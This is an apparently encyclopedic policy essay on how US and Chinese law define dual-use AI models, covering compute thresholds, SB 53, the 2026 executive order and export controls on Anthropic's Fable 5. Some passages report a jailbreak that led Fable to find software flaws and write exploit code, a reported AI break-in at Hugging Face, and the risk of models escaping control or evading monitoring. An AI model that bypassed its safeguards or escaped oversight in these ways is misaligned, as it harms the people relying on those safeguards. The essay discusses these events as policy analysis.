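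The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software flaws and ways to exploit them, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not stop companies from releasing models with alarming results.

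The department also had to set technical conditions for deciding which models needed a report. In the meantime, the order supplied two thresholds. A developer had to report if training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were primarily biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report too, if the machines in one data centre could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections. At that speed, the time needed to reach the general threshold is:

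10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

Real clusters rarely run at their theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the training would take about a month. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in 17 minutes. The biological threshold therefore applied to work that many university groups and small companies could afford.

The definition and the thresholds give different results for the test models.

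| | Protein model | General model | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad data | No, only biological sequences | Yes | Probably |
| Tens of billions of parameters | No, 2 billion | Yes, 400 billion | Yes, 30 billion |
| Wide range of contexts | No | Yes | Arguable |
| Serious risk | Probably, through toxins | Probably, through cyberattacks | Doubtful |
| Meets the definition | No | Probably | Probably not |
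| Passes the interim threshold | Yes, 5×10^23 against 10^23 | No, 5×10^25 against 10^26 | No, 10^24 against 10^26 |

The general model is the kind of system the definition describes, but its developer did not have to report it because training used only half the threshold amount of compute. Doubling the training data would have put it just above the threshold. The protein model used five times the compute threshold that applied to it but did not meet the definition.

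Lawyers could have argued about whether the protein model's developer had to report. Section 4.2(a) concerns potential dual-use foundation models, and a model with 2 billion parameters isn't one. But section 4.2(b) applies the reporting requirements to "any model" above the thresholds. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by the research group Epoch AI, treats biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations as having to report in the interim. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise the lower threshold would have had almost no effect.

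The separate threshold for biological data was a good idea because it covered the protein model without also covering the image model. Its weakness was that it applied only to models trained "primarily" on such data. If a tenth of the general model's training had been on protein sequences, that would have been about 5×10^24 operations, ten times the protein model's entire training, and the developer still would not have had to report it.

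The image model is the clearest case of what the definition leaves out. Any export official would call it dual-use because an army uses it to find targets, but none of the three examples covers target identification. If the army belonged to an enemy of the United States, an American official could perhaps have called that use a serious risk to security. Even then, the developer would not have had to report the model, because it used a hundredth of the compute that triggered reporting.

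### What agencies and researchers built on the term

The NTIA's 2024 report addressed whether the government should restrict models whose weights anyone can download, as the order had asked. It recommended against restrictions for the time being, finding that the evidence didn't yet justify them, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The NTIA based its advice on the risk that open models added compared with closed models and with what people could already do by other means, although most of the order's definition doesn't depend on added risk.

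The report is easy to misquote because NTIA uses "foundation model" to mean "dual-use foundation model", while noting that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities and that other people use the term more broadly. Its "open foundation model" is therefore an open model that is also large and dangerous. A reader who missed the glossary might think the advice covers every downloadable model, including the image model, which probably isn't dual-use in the order's sense.

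NIST used the term in its draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, which it published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The voluntary guidance advised developers to work out how people might misuse a model, measure the danger before release, protect the weights from theft and keep watching for abuse after release. Because it dealt with deliberate misuse, it left out the risk that a model might escape control, which was the third example in the order's definition. NIST was one of two agencies that adopted the definition but set this example aside.

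In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to file reports every quarter. Under the rule, the bureau would have applied the narrow sense of "dual-use" to exports and the broad sense to domestic AI models. It had not finalized the rule when Trump took office.

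Outside government, policy researchers suggested a system of coordinated disclosure for dual-use capabilities. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. For example, a developer that found its new model could break into a common type of industrial control system would tell a government coordinator. The coordinator would alert the agencies and firms best able to strengthen those systems before the model came out.

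The proposal took its working definition from the order but noted that "dual-use" already had conflicting definitions in other fields. Many of the experts interviewed for it thought the existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The proposal called for a clearer threshold for "serious risk" and a longer list of capabilities, including manipulation and the ability to operate without human help. It also called for future definitions to recognise that the same capability may help defenders, which section 3(k) does not do. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them if they get to use it before attackers do.

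### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty, although Congress had not repealed the Defense Production Act. Some testing continued under agreements for NIST to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. These agreements didn't cover every leading company or provide for publishing the results.

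NIST's online glossary still defines *dual-use foundation model* by repeating section 3(k) in full, including the sentence about safeguards. It cites a NIST publication on secure software development as the source and doesn't mention the order, so someone who looks the term up today could easily take the definition for current law.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Legislators have since preferred the term "frontier model", which roughly means a model among the most capable of its time. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) identifies several competing definitions. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and co-authors defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that might have abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". That is close to the definition Biden signed three months later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead requires a frontier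 model to outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year.

A definition based on rank is odd for safety purposes because a model leaves the frontier once an equally good one has been in wide use for a year, even if it can still help somebody make a weapon.

State legislatures set a numerical threshold for training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. As Rijo explains, that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, uses the same two figures. Illinois has its own law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute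 (AEI), a think tank.

California deals with danger separately, under the heading of "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
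- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

These resemble the three examples in Biden's order, but the order covered cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. On a literal reading, California's version covers them only if the model acts largely by itself, so an attack on a power company would fall outside it if a gang directed every step. California also sets a numerical minimum for harm, where the order used only the word "serious". And it excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a lawful American military operation doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, regardless of the death toll.

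New York's legislature originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Two states thus started with different casualty thresholds for the same kind of disaster. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives a company's lawyers something definite to apply.

SB 53 mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Critical safety incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions because they know the most about their models, and public bodies check their claims.

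That arrangement works only if the law covers the events worth learning from. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. This is probably because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, except in some cases where a model deceives its own developer. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, considers the gap a mistake. That seems right, since a law meant to gather early evidence should cover incidents that haven't yet hurt anyone.

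### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026, when he signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The order never uses the phrase "dual-use". Its category is the "covered frontier model", which is defined by cyber capabilities rather than by size or training compute. The order instructs agencies to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model enters the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

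Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order describes the framework as voluntary and says that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the framework will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that the administration has used other powers to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

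In one way this is a better test than a count of operations, because it measures the ability that worries officials. But it is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the NSA has set the score sensibly. A developer also has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas under Biden's thresholds it could estimate its training compute in advance and know where it stood.

The new category is also much narrower because it no longer covers chemical and biological weapons or the evasion of human control. The general model might well qualify because it is good at finding software flaws, but the protein model can't, no matter how dangerous the toxins it designs are.

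The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, which have civilian and military applications. This comparison returns to the narrow sense of "dual-use", whereas Biden's order used the broad one. It fits the NSA's role, but the order on covered frontier models is mainly about defending networks, including those of rural hospitals and community banks. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against criminals who use AI to break into computers.

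| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Dual-use foundation model | Frontier model | Covered frontier model |
| What puts a model in the category | Size, generality and ability at dangerous tasks | More than 10^26 operations | Result of a classified cyber test |
| Harms of concern | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | The same three areas, above a minimum number of victims or amount of damage | Cyberattacks |
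| Main effect | Reports to the government | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Voluntary early access for the government |

### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

Rijo gives the usual reason for relying on training compute, which is that it is easy to count and hard to fake. Developers can also estimate it in advance, but they can't measure how well a model plans a cyberattack until they have trained it.

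One objection to measuring training compute is that it misses some of the ways developers improve their models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws on frontier AI are mostly based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict missing data. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. That extra computation happens each time somebody uses the model, so the training total doesn't include it.

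Stronger evidence came on 4 December 2026 from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had usually been too high. The threshold that Biden's advisers chose in 2023 to identify the next generation of models would have missed much of the generation that arrived three years later.

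*backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic later clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, as the total in California's law does (backslashN, 2026). Most of the year's Claude models therefore probably aren't "frontier models" in California, although Anthropic may still be a large frontier developer because of one or two bigger ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that Anthropic's largest models did pass 10^26, which is consistent with most, but not all, of the models falling below it.

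Nesov also explains why a fixed threshold stops tracking a model's abilities as methods improve. Suppose a certain level of ability first took 3×10^26 operations, and better methods then cut that to a third, or 10^26. Cutting it to a third again would bring it to about 3.3×10^25, well below California's line, but the model would be just as dangerous as the first one. Nesov's figures for Anthropic's models are guesses, but the arithmetic applies to any steady gain in efficiency. backslashN is pessimistic about international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because a secret project could manage with fewer machines than the negotiators had assumed.

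Kaplan's article was a response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. It accounts for efficiency better than compute does, because a better training method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. But as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding.

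Radar Digital reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and Anthropic tested the models under different settings. Still, they make it unlikely that any measure taken at the end of pretraining could gauge danger. Kaplan adds that limits on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

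The obvious response is to lower the threshold. A cutoff of 10^25 operations, the figure at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, was under discussion in Washington in late 2026. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that it would burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the cutoff at about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. If Kaplan is right about Claude, the gap is less than a factor of ten for many of the best models, and the cutoff would be closer to the frontier than Sacks's objection implies.

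Sacks's worry about costs is still reasonable, though the costs depend on what the law requires of companies above the threshold. A full set of tests for weapons-related abilities costs much more than filing a report. California and New York protect small firms by adding a revenue threshold. As a result, a start-up with little revenue escapes the strictest duties even if its model is very dangerous.

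A compute threshold seems most defensible as a way of deciding which models to examine first. It can misclassify models fairly often and still serve that purpose, provided it is low enough and kept up to date. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but changing the threshold takes a new law.

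Anthropic's alternative combines several measures: what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI is doing. Independent evaluators with access to the company would check the results. This would measure danger much better than a count of operations, at least for the few companies large enough to attract evaluators. It would do little about the protein model, whose developer may be a small firm that evaluators overlook. Biden's threshold for biological data would have required that firm to report, but neither California's law nor the June 2026 order contains anything similar.

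## Export controls applied to AI models

Officials wrote most export-control law with machine tools, chemicals and missile parts in mind. Since January 2025, both the United States and China have tried to apply export rules to foundation models. They disagree on whether a foreigner who types a request into a model running on a company's own computers has received an export.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

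In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, including caps on how many some countries could buy. It also added AI model weights to the American export control list for the first time. Exporting a model's weights to any country would require a licence if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Weights that anyone could download were exempt, however capable the model.

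The control gave officials the clear technical limit that export lists need, and it applied only to unpublished weights, whose export a government could still stop. But a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights, which makes a model much easier for a foreign army to get.

President Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which it said stifled American innovation. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule, noting that nobody had ever enforced it.

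The entry might not have helped them anyway when a model did begin to worry them in June 2026. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so this one may have been below the limit. Also, the worry was about people using a model over the internet, who never receive its weights.

### The letter to Anthropic

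Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. The company offered Fable to the public with safeguards that block many requests about computer security. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners to use in defending networks.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the main passage. Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", including its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality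 in real time, so it switched them off for everyone that night.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

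Officials gave a different account. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, assesses such risks. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

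Anthropic had an obvious interest in judging the jailbreak trivial. But outsiders have little other evidence, because the Commerce Department declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the letter. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested its safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extremely strong.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to organisations listed in an annex. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Fable and Mythos on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide again the next day.

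By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively. The company's own list of commitments includes earlier access for government testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

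*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while other models had comparable capabilities. Foreign availability is one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's reasons for leaving an item off its lists. But Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, so the comparison holds only for the simple tasks in the Amazon report. The government also got a new classifier and several promises before it reversed the restriction.

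The embargo imposed by the letter lasted 18 days, but the letter was quite effective at putting pressure on companies. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the supposedly voluntary process in Trump's June order.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department can require a licence for the use of a hosted model, which stays on the developer's computers, only if it shows that export law controls the model and that letting a foreigner use it counts as exporting it.

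The department has difficulty treating the model itself as controlled technology because export law defines "technology" by the other item it helps someone make or use. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter identifies no such item. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled weights, so this was apparently the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

In Lawfare, a site about national security law, law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested a way to fill this gap. If a model explains how to attack a network, its answer may be information needed to use attack software. The answer would then be the controlled technology, and the user plainly receives it. Rozenshtein added that whether this could justify a ban on all foreign access depended on how well Anthropic's filters worked.

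*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not mention individual answers. An answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it, so before then the user has at most potential access to it. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein's theory could support requiring a licence for particular answers, but it is a weak basis for stopping a foreigner from asking Fable to translate a menu.

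The other half of the dispute also depends on the word "release", because a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that, under the department's theory, an export can therefore take place while both the model and the user are in the country. The Harvard essay counters that Anthropic has not released Fable's weights, architecture or source code, because users never see them.

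The bureau's record supports the essay. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that remote access to software isn't an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Its supporters probably wouldn't have needed the bill if the bureau already had that power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

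The government's best reply is that unlimited access to a model resembles a transfer of the model if a user can collect enough answers to make a rough copy. This method of copying, called distillation, involves sending a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract Claude's abilities in this way.

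The essay answers by comparing a model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. With a lot of effort, an engineer can work back from object code to something like the original source code, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States. It is weaker for people abroad, because sending them object code is still an ordinary export, though they too would get only Fable's answers, not the program.

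The essay also mentions that Anthropic could defend itself by citing the exemption in export rules for software that a company has already distributed widely. This defence conflicts with the main argument, because if users never received the software, Anthropic can hardly have distributed it to them.

The letter's breadth surprised the lawyer Brian Egan more than its form did. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers, often as a first step towards a public rule, but that cutting off every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

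Egan, writing before the letter became public, expected it to rely on the department's powers over weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick instead cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Neither explains why a Canadian should need a licence. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the court may never have to rule on that claim.

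The critics seem to have the better legal case, at least for users inside the United States. But on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had to either obey a legally doubtful order at once or risk criminal penalties. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead use a temporary category on its control list and publish the technical limits that concern it, so that every developer could tell whether the controls applied to its models.

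### Foreign spies or any user?

The provision on military-intelligence users fits the narrow sense of "dual-use", but the reported worry about Fable fits the broad sense better. A jailbreak gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, and the person using it could be a Russian officer or an American extortionist. If Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, Lutnick's letter would have let the extortionist keep using both models while some of the engineers who built them lost access.

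The dispute's outcome also suggests that officials were concerned with misuse in general. They accepted a classifier that blocks certain requests from all users. If they had mainly feared foreign armies, they would have wanted Anthropic to check who its customers were.

Some evidence points the other way. Lutnick wrote in the letter of 26 June that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", an export-control term for the danger that something reaches the wrong buyer. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were ones the government trusted. Mayer Brown also thinks public information about the models' offensive abilities gave some basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

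Officials may well have had both worries. They most likely wanted to stop a release they considered unsafe, had no law written for that purpose, and used the available law that worked fastest. Egan similarly argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have no tool except private letters to individual companies. Egan also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent procedure.

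### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that are banned from export or need an export licence (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Twelve concern solar power and five biomedicine.

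The two ministries relied on China's general law on foreign trade and its regulations on importing and exporting technology, which did not require them to show that a technology has a military use. Some of the solar entries, such as methods for making perovskite cells, look more like protection for an industry than a response to danger, although Chinese officials present the whole list as a matter of security.

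According to Xinhua, the draft would prohibit the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said people could use the malicious-code technology to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of "non-state actors". The spokesperson also mentioned keeping AI under human control. This reasoning goes well beyond military use and is close to the broad sense of "dual-use".

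Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports two export prohibitions. One covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and the other covers agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or central government work. The danger is probably that a foreign buyer would learn something about the Chinese state, whatever the buyer's purpose. Neither sense of "dual-use" fits this concern well, because it is closer to protecting official secrets.

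The distinction between finding flaws and writing malicious code will be hard to apply to general-purpose models. A program that only searches for flaws fits the restricted entry, but a large language model that finds flaws well can usually also write code to exploit them. Officials would have to decide which ability determines the model's category.

The draft is clearer than American law about hosted models. The spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad counts as exporting technology, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface (a connection that lets other software send it requests) does not. The draft also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which is surprising, since the technology does leave the country in that case.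 Perhaps officials assume that a version small enough for a phone lacks the abilities that worry them.

| | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a hosted model | Not an export under the bureau's older opinions, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for 18 days | Not an export |
| A company sends closed weights abroad | Probably a transfer of technology, but the only entry written for weights never took effect in practice | Needs a licence if the technology is restricted, with automatic approval for lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
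| A developer publishes weights | Generally outside export controls | Automatic approval at publication, and outside the controls afterwards |

China's approach suits companies that want to sell AI services abroad, and it keeps the weights, which a customer could fine-tune, under official supervision. But it does little about misuse, because a criminal in another country who bypasses a hosted model's safeguards can use the restricted capability without anyone having exported anything. Distillation is also just as possible through a Chinese API as through an American one.

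Most of this is still a proposal, and the public could comment on it until 15 November. But since the day of the announcement, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies. This also applies to exports they had begun but not completed. Registration is required when a company sells the rights to a technology, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The exporter must state who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how much they are expected to pay.

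Under the ownership rule, an export can take place without any files leaving China. If a foreign firm buys a laboratory in Hangzhou, the laboratory has to register even if its engineers and computers stay there. American deemed exports are similar but depend on the nationality of the person who learns about the technology, rather than on who controls it, as in the Chinese rule.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

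On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued another rule on hardware. Chinese companies already needed an American licence to receive the most advanced AI chips, but they could rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The new rule requires a licence to supply these chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of those countries.

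The rule also requires the owner or operator of a data centre to get a licence if it takes on such customers after it has its chips. Data centres that were already serving these customers and want to continue must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule separately requires licences for shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States can avoid the shipment requirement by reporting to the bureau.

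This is legally much more conventional than the letter to Anthropic. The bureau controls a physical object and sets conditions on how its owner uses it, so it doesn't have to argue that renting computing power is an export. Under American rules, changing the use or user of a controlled item within a foreign country can count as a transfer that needs a licence.

The bureau justifies the rule mainly by military and intelligence uses, including help with weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. It also mentions cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". (Following a recent executive order, it calls the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.) Although these harms are broad, the rule identifies customers by where they are headquartered, as the narrow sense of "dual-use" would suggest.

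One exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips. Suppliers need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that shoppers and social media users see, because the bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent a large number of chips in Malaysia to rank its products, but a supplier needs a licence to provide the same chips to a neighbouring company that wants to train a language model.

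This line is sensible if officials can tell the two apart, but Hickey rated the distinguishability of computing power as only low to medium. A data centre operator knows who its customers are and how much computing power they use, but often doesn't know what they are calculating. A customer could rank products during the day and train a model at night. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the bureau's mention of disinformation, because a social network's recommender system determines which political messages millions of people see.

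### The three test models

None of the test models would have needed a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule. The general model used half the computation at which the rule required a licence, and the protein model used 1/200 of that threshold. The image model was also below the threshold, and its weights are open.

An "is informed" letter has no such threshold, so the Commerce Department could send one to any American developer. The general model is the most likely target because, like Fable, it has closed weights and safeguards and is good at finding software flaws. But the law fits the protein model better, because the department can send these letters for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and the protein model can design toxins. If its developer sent the weights to a suspicious laboratory abroad, officials could require a licence without any new theory about remote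 access.

Under the Chinese draft, the developer of the general model could freely sell access to foreigners, but would probably need a licence to install the model on a foreign bank's computers, because finding software flaws is a restricted ability. The protein model would fall under the biomedicine entries only if officials interpreted one of them broadly, since they deal with disease-causing microbes, cell and gene therapies, and a class of drugs made from short strands of genetic material. The image model is already public, so the draft does not cover it.

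The chip rule would matter if the three developers were Chinese and rented their computing power abroad. A leading AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. With 10,000 such chips, training the general model would take:

5×10^25 ÷ (10^4 × 4×10^14) ≈ 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The image model would take the same time on 200 chips, and the protein model would need only 100. An order for 10,000 chips is hard to hide and is surely the kind the bureau has in mind, but an order for 100 could easily pass as ordinary business. The chip rule therefore has the same weakness as a compute threshold, since it restricts the protein model least.

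### Weights that anyone can download

American and Chinese officials disagree about hosted models, but both leave published weights mostly unrestricted. One reason is the principle of free access to information. The Harvard essay connects the constitutional protection of that access with the American exemption for widely distributed software. Another reason is practical, since a licence cannot control where a file goes once thousands of people have copied it.

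The exemption produces odd results. Anthropic found in its comparison that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai was offering the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for public download while the Chinese government was consulting on its limits for AI cyber tools. Under the draft, a company that publishes a restricted AI technology gets automatic approval, which Xinhua describes as nearly immediate. This would give officials a record of releases but no time to stop them. A company that wants to install the same model for a single foreign customer may have to wait for a decision.

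Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the stronger claim that such controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, with objects that inspectors can track by serial number. The June episode counts against that claim. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours, without anyone inspecting anything, because everyone who used them depended on computers that the company or its partners ran. A hosted service is a chokepoint even though it isn't a physical object, until the developer releases the weights.

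Chips are the obvious alternative for open models. A government that limits access to large numbers of chips can slow the training of the next powerful model, whether or not its developer plans to publish it. It can also make it more expensive to run a published model for millions of people. But chip controls have almost no effect on someone who wants to adapt a model that is already available. The army in the test case needed about 1.8×10^19 operations to fine-tune the image model for finding targets. At the speed assumed above, a single chip could do that in:

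1.8×10^19 ÷ (4×10^14) = 4.5×10^4 seconds, or about twelve and a half hours

No licensing system can stop an army from getting a single chip. Governments would have a better chance of controlling the hardware that acts on an AI model's output, such as a drone fitted to drop grenades. Existing lists of military equipment can already cover this kind of hardware.

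## Dual-use requests: how developers decide what a model may answer

A company that runs a model on its own computers can decide request by request whether to answer. AI developers therefore also apply the term "dual-use" to single requests. A request is dual-use when the same answer would serve both a legitimate user and a harmful one. Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the same code, which breaks into a certain kind of server through a known flaw. One owns such a server and wants to check that a repair worked, while the other wants to steal somebody's data.

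Here "dual-use" has its broad sense, but it describes a single request rather than a model or a field of research. Anthropic calls AI as a whole "fundamentally a dual-use technology", which doesn't help anyone decide whether to answer a particular question. Most requests to a dual-use model are harmless, and a model can receive a dual-use question that it is too weak to answer well.

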